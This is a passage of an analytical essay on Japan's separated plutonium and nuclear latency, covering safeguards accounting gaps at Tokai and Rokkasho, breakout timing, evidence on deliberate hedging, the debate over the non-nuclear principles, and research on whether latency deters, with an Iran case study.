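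Taking those inventories every week is impractical because a full clean-out and measurement of a large plant takes about a week. Operators must instead measure plutonium inside running equipment, which is less accurate. Slow theft is also harder to catch than sudden theft. Somebody who took 1 kg a week would stay under a 5 kg weekly alarm and have about 50 kg after a year. Adding up the weekly results helps detect this if the measurement errors are random, because they partly cancel. It does not remove the error from an instrument that always reads slightly high.

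Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant had a system of this kind, which its operator and European safeguards officials described in 2001 as fully operational. A pipe there later leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed in 2005, releasing liquid inside the plant that contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or about 24 significant quantities. The plant's accounting staff were the first to spot the loss, since several safety instruments had failed, but detection took far longer than the IAEA's goal of one month for separated plutonium.

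Containment makes up for some of the weakness in the plutonium accounts. Even with a gap in the accounts, anyone removing plutonium would have to get it past thick walls, cameras, radiation monitors and inspectors, whom the IAEA can keep at a plant whenever it runs. Japan's own inspectors spent 717 person-days at its reprocessing plants in 2025, an average of about two people a day, although the plants separated no plutonium.

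This reply is convincing about a thief inside the plant, but less so about a government, which controls the building and the staff and employs the national inspectors. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards, who called "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. A state diverting plutonium would not cooperate in that way. Lyman also points out that the IAEA shares its laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, which makes tampering easier.

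Secretly diverting plutonium from a Japanese plant would still be very risky, because one suspicious employee or camera image could expose it. The IAEA considers this deterrent effect essentially impossible to quantify. Japan would also have little reason to take the risk, since it already holds more plutonium than a first arsenal needs. Lyman notes that small diversions may matter less for states that can break out quickly and on a large scale than for terrorists who want only a few weapons.

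### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan has had large gaps in its plutonium accounts. The first was at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, which makes MOX fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed unusual amounts of powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg.

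The operator, a state corporation called PNC, had worked with American experts from Los Alamos on an instrument to measure the powder without opening the equipment. The instrument's uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was inside the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that someone had taken enough for a bomb. It wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder, but PNC refused.

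The dispute lasted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent 100 million dollars removing and replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had therefore probably been in the equipment. But the remainder may have exceeded one significant quantity, and the figure came more than two years after the problem became public.

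Tokai also had a stock of impure scrap, which press reports in the mid-1990s estimated to contain 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Instruments could measure the most contaminated scrap only to within 10 to 50 per cent, while the international standard was 4 per cent. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to sample properly.

The gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant was larger. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that, since 1977, the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than the power stations were supposed to have sent. This was nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium it had handled, or about one significant quantity a year. Part of the gap could come from errors in the original estimates, because reactor operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel from how long the fuel was in the reactor, and the plant can measure it only after dissolving the fuel.

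A few months later Japan revised the unexplained amount down to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes left over from the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. Lyman doubts anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. He reports no evidence that Japan diverted any of it. However, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and an explanation that came 26 years after the plant opened is not timely detection.

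The latest MUF figures are much smaller. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that the reprocessing plants were 3.2 kg short in 2025 and that the fuel plant at Tokai had 0.5 kg more than its books showed. Both amounts are below one significant quantity, but the plants separated no plutonium and made no fuel that year, so the figures are little evidence of how well accounting would work at Rokkasho with several tonnes of new plutonium passing through it.

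### How much time a detection buys

Detecting a diversion helps only if there is time to respond. The IAEA plans its inspections around conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It also sets timeliness goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The table gives the conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition.

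| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium oxide, MOX and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Almost all the separated plutonium in Japan is in the second group. The IAEA may accept longer timeliness goals for a state that has received the broader conclusion. Japan's clean record could therefore, in principle, allow inspectors more time to notice a diversion, although the plutonium would be no harder to convert.

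Safeguards can prevent a bomb only if the following condition holds:

breakout time > detection time + time to decide and act

Suppose a state has built and tested everything except the plutonium parts. It removes MOX powder the day after an inspection, and the inspectors discover this a month later, exactly meeting their goal. By the IAEA's estimates, the metal parts would by then have been ready for nine to 23 days, so there would be no warning time.

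More frequent inspections would help only up to a point. If inspectors saw the powder leave and reported it the same day, other governments would still have only one to three weeks, plus the time to assemble the device. In that time the IAEA would have to question the state and report to its Board of Governors, the Board would have to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and the Council would have to agree on a response. Cochran argues that even the reports would take too long. Such steps can be slow. At the Tokai fuel plant, PNC and the IAEA could not agree on how to measure the missing plutonium until their disagreement became public. Safeguards can therefore fail to prevent a bomb even when every inspection works, because inspections cannot lengthen the time it takes to convert the material.

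Cochran thinks the official conversion times may be too long. By his estimate, a small shielded laboratory could turn several significant quantities of plutonium compounds into metal in a few days. But he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, which supports the IAEA's estimate for metal. The estimate of one to three months for spent fuel assumes a state already has a plant to reprocess it. Cochran cites an American study which estimated that building a small, crude plant would take four to six months, and that the plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after it began operating.

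The strongest objection to using these figures for Japan is that conversion time is not breakout time. The IAEA assumes the state has already tested its processes and built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. No Japanese organisation is known to have done that work, so Japan would probably need much longer than three weeks, and other governments might have enough time to respond. But safeguards hardly cover that work, and Carlson considers it much harder to monitor than nuclear material. If Japan did it unnoticed, its breakout time could fall from years to weeks while its plutonium accounts remained in order.

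A usable arsenal needs a means of delivery as well as bombs, so other governments could still act after a state completed its first device. But they would then be dealing with a state that might have a bomb.

The preface to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) describes a private warning that State Department planners gave their superiors around 1968, before the treaty was in force. They said that treaty members without nuclear weapons could come within weeks of an arsenal by collecting weapons-usable fuel and calling it peaceful. Carlson reaches a similar conclusion about separated plutonium today, and thinks the treaty's drafters relied too much on safeguards for timely warning.

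### Leaving the treaty

A state can end inspections without cheating by withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice under Article X. During those months it could keep its plutonium under seal, and Article II would still forbid it to make bomb parts. When the withdrawal took effect, both that ban and the comprehensive safeguards agreement would end, and the state could begin converting its plutonium. If it had already prepared the rest of the weapon, it could have metal parts one to three weeks later.

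This lawful route would give other governments roughly fifteen weeks of warning in total, more than a secret diversion would. They would also know exactly when the notice expired. The state would have broken no rule, but the Security Council could still decide that the withdrawal threatened peace if its permanent members agreed.

North Korea, which was already in breach of its safeguards agreement, is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it did so in January 2003, it claimed that the notice it had given in 1993 and then suspended was still valid, and that only one day of the required three months remained.

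Other governments still had plenty of time to respond, because North Korea did not test a weapon for another 45 months. According to Carlson, it is the only state to have violated the treaty and then acquired nuclear weapons. Enough warning gives governments a chance to stop a breakout, but they must be willing and able to act on it.

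## Is Japan keeping a weapons option on purpose?

Inspectors can establish where Japan's plutonium is, but not why Japan has it. Evidence on whether Japan is deliberately keeping a weapons option therefore has to come from government papers, politicians' remarks and the choices Japanese governments made when the civil case for plutonium weakened.

### The 1969 policy paper

The most quoted evidence is a sentence from a paper that a committee of senior Foreign Ministry officials wrote in September 1969, while the government was deciding whether to sign the NPT. The committee proposed that Japan should not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the treaty, but should "always maintain the economic and technical potential to manufacture nuclear weapons" and take care that nobody restricted this potential. The Mainichi Shimbun revealed the paper in 1994. The Christian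 Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* relayed the newspaper's account that Japan had secretly decided on this course and that officials had drafted the paper as a policy guideline.

The full text, which Japan's Foreign Ministry (2010) released with the results of a search of its archives, weakens that account. In the preface, the officials wrote that they did not intend the paper as a guideline for the whole ministry. They also judged that Japan could not build its own deterrent against the Soviet Union and China, whatever its constitution allowed, and would have to rely on the United States. Still, the paper had some political standing, since the foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, attended two of the committee's four meetings on it.

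The ministry searched its archives because of a television programme about talks with West Germany in February 1969. Egon Bahr, who led the German side, had reported to his foreign minister that Japanese planners expected "extraordinary events" within 10 to 15 years of signing the treaty, such as an Indian bomb or a nuclear deal between Washington and Beijing, that would let Japan escape its obligations. Some younger officials had also told him that even careful inspection could not stop a state from extracting about 5 per cent of its fissile material. They were probably too confident, since Miller's formula puts the smallest reliably detectable loss at about 3.3 per cent of a year's plutonium. The Japanese minutes contain none of these remarks, and the three surviving Japanese officials did not remember them. The ministry concluded that it could not completely rule out that the remarks were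 made. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010) took this as an effective admission.

Some of the most revealing evidence from this period was public. When Japan signed the NPT in February 1970, its government pointed to the right of withdrawal in Article X. The ministry then explained, in a paper for outside readers, that Japan could of course leave the NPT if the United States ended its security treaty and put Japan in danger. The same officials argued against a Japanese bomb, because a small arsenal would deter nobody and a large one would ruin taxpayers. They treated Japan's renunciation of nuclear weapons as conditional on American protection, but did not connect this to the plutonium programme.

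### The secret studies

Between 1968 and 1970, four academics also studied the question for the Cabinet Research Office, the prime minister's intelligence staff. Their first volume, on technology and finance, concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs without difficulty. The second, on strategy and diplomacy, argued against building them.

This is doubtful evidence of planning. Kurosaki's *Nuclear energy and nuclear-weapon potential* compares the first volume with a 1965 American study and finds that the Japanese team did not investigate every feasible route to a bomb, although a government preparing to build one presumably would have. Hidetake Kakihana, a core member of the team, recalled that he and most of his colleagues opposed a Japanese bomb. The Cabinet Research Office even printed a lightly edited version of the second volume in its monthly bulletin in 1970.

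Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's own views are harder to dismiss. In December 1967 he announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Nine months later, according to his secretary's journal, which Kurosaki cites, Sato privately suggested that he might resign after calling for Japan to arm itself with nuclear weapons. The secretary told him that it was too early. Sato nevertheless signed the NPT.

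In May 1995, the month the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, three defence officials completed another confidential study, the Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). They asked what kind of nuclear option could be appropriate for Japan and how the government could explain it to the world. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture* includes the full text and an unofficial English translation. Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that the studies of 1968, 1970 and 1995 all found that the costs and constraints would outweigh the benefits.

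These studies show that Japanese governments took the option seriously enough to examine it about once a generation. The studies are poor evidence of hedging, since a government that meant to stay non-nuclear would also want to know the consequences of changing its mind.

### Politicians and the 2012 law

Some politicians have openly described civil nuclear power as a deterrent. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister, told the magazine Sapio in 2011 that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its commercial reactors as a tacit deterrent, because they would allow it to make a warhead quickly. The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, made a similar argument about plutonium in an editorial that year. Nobusuke Kishi, prime minister in the late 1950s, wrote in his memoirs that advances in peaceful nuclear technology would raise Japan's weapons potential and so give it a stronger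 voice abroad.

In 2012 parliament added "national security" to the aims of nuclear safety in the Atomic Energy Basic Act, the 1955 law that limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Critics in Japan and South Korea thought the change could allow nuclear weapons. The sponsors replied that the phrase referred to safeguards and to protecting nuclear material from terrorists. Their reading is plausible, because the amendment came with the law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which handles both tasks. Parliament also kept the restriction to peaceful purposes.

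Ishiba's remark is better evidence because he gave a military reason for keeping civil plants, but he was in opposition at the time. He became prime minister in October 2024 and served for about a year, and Japan separated no plutonium in 2024 or 2025. The remark shows that a leading politician valued latency, but it doesn't show that any government ran the fuel cycle to preserve it.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with weapons

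Japan's official reason for the fuel cycle is energy security. *Japan's Plutonium Reprocessing Dilemma*, a 2005 article by Shinichi Ogawa and Michael Schiffer in Arms Control Today, reported that nuclear power, then supplied by 53 reactors, had raised the country's energy self-sufficiency from an estimated 4 per cent to 20 per cent. Reprocessing and breeder reactors were meant to raise it further.

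This explains why Japan started reprocessing, but it is a weaker explanation of why Japan continues. Without breeder reactors, reprocessing yields little extra fuel and is expensive. Ogawa and Schiffer cited a calculation by Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel that reprocessing 32,000 tonnes of spent fuel and recycling the plutonium would cost Japan about $60 billion extra. Carlson argues that a fuel cycle without a convincing technical or economic reason may be the only visible sign of a hedge, and by that test Japan looks suspicious.

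Carlson's test leaves out local politics. In 1998 JNFL promised Aomori prefecture and Rokkasho village in writing that it would take measures, including removing the spent fuel stored there, if reprocessing ran into serious difficulty. The site now holds about 3,000 tonnes. If Japan abandoned reprocessing, power companies might have to take this fuel back, and some of their reactors would then run out of storage space and shut down. The companies would also have to write off a plant they have been paying for since 1993.

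In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the Democratic Party cabinet planned to end nuclear power by the 2030s, which would have left no reactors to use the plutonium. The village assembly of Rokkasho, in Aomori Prefecture, warned that it would demand the removal of the spent fuel if reprocessing ended, and the cabinet kept reprocessing in its plan. The dispute with Aomori is enough to explain that decision, though the outcome would have looked the same if officials were also protecting a weapons option.

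### Veto players

The political scientist Jacques Hymans developed the institutional side of this argument in a 2011 article on veto players, the actors whose agreement a government needs to change policy. Few people controlled Japanese nuclear policy in the 1950s, but power companies, rival ministries, advisory commissions and prefectural governors later gained enough influence to block major changes. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would need some of these people to hand over plants, staff and material, and many would have commercial or political reasons to refuse.

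The argument also helps explain why the plutonium remains. Aomori can obstruct an end to reprocessing, much as power companies could obstruct military use of the plutonium. Japan could therefore keep its latency for decades without anyone in government choosing it as a policy. This fits Kurosaki's finding that Japan's weapons potential grew out of poor coordination between political actors in the 1960s.

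Hymans's argument makes a slow, deliberate drift towards a bomb unlikely, but it is weaker for a rapid effort in an emergency. Veto players block change in ordinary politics. If the United States abandoned Japan during a war, however, parliament could pass new laws and a frightened public might support them. Building a nuclear weapon might also require the cooperation of only a few hundred specialists.

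Public opinion is another constraint, with the same limit. Albessard cites a 2023 survey in which 66.8 per cent of Japanese supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament and 85 per cent wanted to keep American nuclear protection. Many people evidently wanted both, and they would have to choose if the protection failed.

### Insurance or bargaining

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, a state that shortens its path to a bomb in case an ally stops protecting it. He separates hedgers by what would make them build a bomb. His other two types are the technical hedger, which has the capability but no particular plan to use it, and the hard hedger, which deliberately waits at the threshold.

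The ministry's 1970 explanation of when Japan might leave the NPT fits Narang's description closely, but the history of the plutonium fits it less well. Japan adopted its recycling policy eight years before China's first nuclear test, and it was separating no plutonium in 2025, when doubts about American protection grew. Narang could reply that an insured state need only keep its existing policy, and that Japan already has more than enough plutonium. His label therefore describes how Japan could use the stock better than it explains how Japan came to have it.

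In *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, Albessard (2022) argued that Tokyo cultivates latency as a diplomatic lever, to restrain China and North Korea and to press Washington for stronger guarantees. This works only if others believe that Japan might build a bomb, so ambiguous remarks by politicians can help even if nobody prepares a weapon. But in his 2026 paper he wrote that a coordinated strategy of latency at the highest levels remains impossible to prove, and warned against overestimating such remarks.

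Other scholars disagree less than their choice of terms suggests. Samuels and Schoff quote Mike Mochizuki's view that it made sense for Japan to keep at least a latent capability. They also point out that Llewelyn Hughes, who rejects the term "hedging", accepts that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar".

Some officials wanted to preserve a weapons option in 1969, and some politicians have since drawn attention to it. Nobody has produced a document showing that a government built, sized or kept a plant for that purpose. Under Sagan's definition of hedging, which requires deliberate government action, the claim that Japan is hedging is unproven. The claim is stronger under Levite's definition, which also covers keeping up the appearance of an option, but only if the politicians' remarks reflected government policy.

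### How long a bomb would take

Estimates of Japan's breakout time run from days to years because people are timing different things.

| Estimate | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, then US vice president, 2016 | "Virtually overnight" | Nothing stated |
| IAEA conversion time for plutonium oxide or MOX | 1–3 weeks | Japan has already built and tested the rest of the bomb |
| Press estimates, such as one NBC News reported in 2014 | About six months | Japan uses existing plutonium and develops the device very quickly |
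| Internal Japanese government paper, reported by the Sankei Shimbun in 2006 | At least 3–5 years | Japan makes new weapon-grade plutonium for a small warhead |

Material and device can be prepared at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

breakout time ≈ the longer of (time to prepare the plutonium, time to develop the device) + time to assemble it

If Japan used the MOX powder it has, preparing the plutonium would take weeks, and the total time would depend on the device. The 2006 paper by officials judged plutonium from power reactors unsuitable and favoured building a graphite reactor to make better material, which would take years. It estimated that the project would need several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen.

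The choice of plutonium therefore accounts for much of the gap between six months and five years. A crude bomb could use the existing stock, so the 2006 figure is too long for a first device, though it may be reasonable for a missile warhead. Six months looks too short unless Japan had already done much of the weapons work in secret. Albessard lists detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation among the technologies that Japan has not fully mastered. A first crude device in one to three years seems more likely than either extreme, but nobody outside a weapons programme can check this engineering judgement.

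All these estimates also start from a firm decision to build a weapon. They leave out the time a cabinet would need to overcome Hymans's veto players, and the danger Japan would face while it built the weapon. Albessard considers it inconceivable that China, North Korea or Russia would fail to notice the work. Japan would then be exposed to retaliation before it had a nuclear weapon to deter them.

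### The argument over hosting American weapons

The recent dispute in Japan is mostly about whether to allow nuclear weapons into the country, not whether to build them. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, declined to tell parliament whether the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would stay in the country's three main security documents, which her government was about to revise. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu 2026) traces her position to a 2024 book. She wrote there that Japan could keep refusing to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but that refusing to let them in was unrealistic if it expected American nuclear protection.

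A month later, an official advising Takaichi on security told reporters off the record that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. According to press accounts, the official also conceded that this was unrealistic in the near term. The remark went well beyond the prime minister's position, and the government responded that it still upheld the principles. The remark is evidence that someone close to power favours a bomb, but it does not indicate a programme to build one.

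The review moved forward in 2026. In June the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in Takaichi's coalition, called for a "realistic review" of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). In October Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the three non-nuclear principles but that their wording was open to discussion. On 10 November Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that the government was considering an explicit exception for emergencies and planned to finish the revision by the end of the year.

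The exception would put an existing position in writing. In 2010 Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, told parliament that if Japan could not be defended without a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and explain its decision to the public. Later governments kept to this answer. In practice the ban was never strict. According to Kuramitsu, a secret 1960 understanding let American ships carry nuclear weapons through Japanese ports without consulting Tokyo, and a secret 1969 agreement allowed the weapons to return to Okinawa in an extreme crisis.

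Voters are divided over the principles. Kuramitsu cites an August 2025 Asahi Shimbun poll in which 69 per cent supported upholding them, and a Nikkei poll that December in which 46 per cent wanted to uphold them and 39 per cent wanted to review them.

Hosting American weapons would not shorten Japan's breakout time, because the United States would keep control of them and Japan would gain no material or skill. Kuramitsu suggests that a clearer arrangement could reduce Japan's incentive to build its own weapons by making American protection more credible. Japan's principles against possessing and producing nuclear weapons are not under review. They do not limit latency, since Japan can separate tonnes of plutonium without possessing or producing a weapon.

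A proposal for nuclear-powered submarines could matter more for latency. *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Kyodo report that the government's draft would commit it to start considering them and reach an early conclusion. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as submarine propulsion. If Japan built such submarines and made their fuel itself, inspectors could lose sight of some enriched uranium that they now monitor. Japan has not decided to do so.

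Chinese commentators have treated all these changes as steps towards a Japanese bomb. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, a Shanghai lecturer's opinion article in the state-run Global Times, cited both the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium and the 1969 paper. The lecturer argued that Japan had an undeclared fourth principle of preserving the potential to make nuclear weapons, and that the emergency exception was a cover for seeking them.

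The lecturer's plutonium figure and the 1969 sentence are accurate, but his conclusion does not follow from them. He did not mention that more than three-quarters of the plutonium is in Britain and France, or that the officials said their paper was not ministry-wide policy. He also treated permission for American weapons to enter Japan as a move to acquire Japanese ones. His claim that Japan restarted reactors partly to build up material for weapons is also weak, because Japan already has far more plutonium in spent fuel than it can reprocess.

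Changes in wording can still affect how neighbours judge Japan's intentions. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), relaying the Asahi Shimbun, reported that the government might drop its reference to the non-nuclear principles, and a promise not to become a threatening military power, from the preamble to its arms-export rules. Some members of the ruling party had doubts. The change would not affect Japan's capability, but it would withdraw one of the government's public assurances about how it means to use that capability.

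### What a clean inspection record says about intent

Japan's supporters often answer such suspicions with its clean safeguards record. Japan was also the first state with civil power reactors to bring an additional protocol into force. Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, helps to show how much this record proves:

odds of hedging after seeing the record = odds before × (chance of a clean record if Japan hedges ÷ chance of a clean record if it does not)

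If Japan were hedging, it would have had little reason to break the safeguards rules. The material and plants it would need are lawful and declared, while a violation could lead to the loss of imported fuel and American protection. The chance of a clean record is therefore close to 100 per cent whether or not Japan is hedging, so the record should hardly change anyone's opinion about hedging.

The same record is much better evidence against a secret bomb programme, because such a programme would probably divert material or use undeclared plants, and inspectors would have some chance of finding either.

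Evidence about hedging has to come from choices that Japan would make differently depending on whether it wanted a weapons option or only a civil programme. Such choices have been rare so far because of Aomori's hold over the spent fuel. If the prefecture released JNFL from its promise, or the companies found other storage, Japan's next decision would be better evidence. Continuing to separate plutonium that no reactor was ready to burn would make the civil explanations much less convincing, while stopping would make the case for hedging much weaker.

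## Does latency deter, provoke or lead to a bomb?

Japan has separated plutonium since 1977 without building a bomb or having its plants attacked. One country's record cannot show whether latency affected either outcome, so political scientists have compared all the states that have enriched uranium or reprocessed spent fuel.

### How many latent states built a bomb

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) tried to list every enrichment and reprocessing plant that any country had begun to build between 1939 and 2012. They started from the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, since a state without one was very unlikely to manage the harder technology. They included a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

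Several of the ten weapon states, beginning with the United States, built their plants to make bombs, so these figures do not mean that a latent state has a one in three chance of building one. Fuhrmann and Tkach also recorded which plants had a military use, and 22 of the 31 countries had at least one. All ten weapon states must be among the 22, because any plant that made bomb material counts as military. The other nine countries had only civil plants, and none of them has built a bomb.

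That zero partly reflects the coding, since a state that turned a civil programme to weapons would have moved into the military group. India came close to this. It made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea did join, but it was already in breach when it built its bomb. No state on record has therefore kept every rule and then built a weapon, but few states with large civil plants have had a strong reason to try.

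### Whether a plant keeps attackers away

Fuhrmann and Tkach also tested whether latency discourages attack. For pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, they looked at whether the first state started a militarised dispute with the second, which can be a threat or show of force as well as fighting. They counted a state without nuclear weapons as latent if it had even one operating enrichment or reprocessing plant. Latent states were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute, with the other variables held at their averages. This result remained when the model included active bomb programmes. Latent states also seemed 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that result disappeared when the model included bomb programmes.

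Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different design. They examined several military and bargaining outcomes and found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and predicted that it was more likely to harm than help Iran's economy and security.

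Both findings could be true if latency discourages small challenges but does little to deter serious ones. Still, a result that disappears when researchers change the outcome and the design is weak support for a policy. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their evidence preliminary and said they had shown a correlation, not a cause.

### When latency might deter

Matthew Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms*, explains when a state without a bomb can deter others. Its first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways such a state can do this. In "deterrence by proliferation", a state threatens to build a weapon if another state crosses some line, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977, when his country had a small reprocessing facility. In "deterrence by delayed attack", it threatens to build a weapon and then use it. "Deterrence by doubt" needs no threat, because the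 state is so close to a bomb that an enemy cannot be sure it lacks one.

The delay before punishment weakens all three. An attacker may expect to win the war, or to destroy the plants, before the victim can finish a weapon. Leaders also tend to give less weight to harm that will fall on a successor. And a state that carries out the threat harms itself, because building a bomb brings sanctions and the loss of allies. Kenneth Waltz, who thought that actual nuclear weapons kept the peace, called deterrence by latency shaky at best. He expected latent rivals in a crisis to race each other to a first weapon.

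Latency can also provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants.

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems if it has a known enrichment or reprocessing plant, if the stakes are high enough to make its threat believable, and if it shows restraint. He calls a programme unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a national priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. Restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation because an enemy that believes the bomb is coming anyway gains nothing by holding back.

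To test the theory, Fuhrmann compiled a larger list of about 250 sites in 33 countries. In a talk published by UCLA (2024), he described one test on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He measured how much the similarity of their United Nations votes changed after one of them gained a plant, and compared this with the change in otherwise similar pairs. When the new latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 per cent closer for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart.

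Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, reports that latency with restraint was also associated with fewer crises, more American troops for allies and a lower risk of rivals building bombs. Latency without restraint was associated with unreliable deterrence, arms races and a danger of preventive attack. These are associations across the whole set of states, which he supplements with twenty case studies.

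### Why a middle level may bargain best

Tristan Volpe studies latency as a tool of compellence, which tries to make another state give something up, whereas deterrence tries to stop it from acting. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state seeking concessions from Washington can have too little latency or too much. If it has too little, nobody believes it could build a bomb, and if it has too much, nobody believes its promise to stop once it gets what it wants.

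His 2023 book compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. According to New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, he places the best position around the capacity to produce bomb material. A simple product, which is an illustration and not Volpe's own mathematics, shows why the middle can win:

bargaining power = chance that others believe the threat × chance that others believe the promise

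Let L be latency on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that others believe the threat with probability L and the promise with probability 1 − aL, where a measures how fast latency reduces trust. Bargaining power is then L(1 − aL), which peaks at L = 1/(2a). If a is 1, the peak is at L = 1/2. If a is 1/2 or less, bargaining power rises across the whole scale.

The second result helps explain why Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree. Fuhrmann thinks being closer to a bomb strengthens deterrence, provided the state can still reassure others. Japan's alliance and inspections may keep the value of *a* low, so that extra latency only slightly reduces others' trust in it. For Iran, *a* was probably high.

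### What these comparisons cannot separate

The statistical studies cover thousands of pairs of states, but these include only about thirty latent states, and much of a state's behavior in a given year repeats the year before. Attacks on nuclear plants are even rarer. A few unusual countries can therefore determine whether a study finds an effect.

States also choose latency, often because they feel threatened. This would make latency appear to invite more attacks than it does, and could hide a real deterrent effect. Latency can also look like a stronger deterrent than it is. Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands built plants under American protection, which would have discouraged attackers in any case. Statistical controls can correct only for the differences that researchers know how to measure.

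Intent is the hardest thing to measure. Fuhrmann and Tkach's test does not distinguish a laboratory from a commercial plant, and it distinguishes a bomb programme from a fuel business only when they add a separate variable for weapons work. Fuhrmann's later test codes intent from what the latent state was doing, but his theory depends on what its rivals believed. He acknowledged this in the UCLA talk, saying that officials within one government can disagree about another state's intentions and that he came to treat the statistics as secondary to the case studies. His result may also partly reflect reverse causation, since a government whose relations with a rival are improving will find it easier to forgo the bomb.

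### Iran from 2019 to 2026

Iran, unlike Japan, openly tried to use latency as protection. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which takes very little further work to bring to weapon grade. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

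The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 128 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in late October 2023 and about 441 kg on 13 June 2025. By the agency's measure, about 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the 2025 stock was enough for ten. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct in the regional war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, says that Iran could also have used 60 per cent uranium directly in a crude device. When that war began, Iran needed weeks to make enough weapon-grade uranium for its first bomb.

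According to the study, Iran's leaders probably saw their threshold status as an advantage until about April 2024. They expanded enrichment, praised that status in public and, for the first time, threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. At first this seems to have helped dissuade Washington from responding more strongly to attacks by Iran's allies in the region. As Iran's missiles and allied militias proved weaker than expected, the programme itself needed protection. Iran stopped advertising it, tried to lower tensions and quietly moved its weapons work forward. Until mid-2024, American intelligence had judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

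The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June its Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, as it had in 2005. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran had declared its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and inspectors had been measuring it, so the Board's finding did not concern that material.

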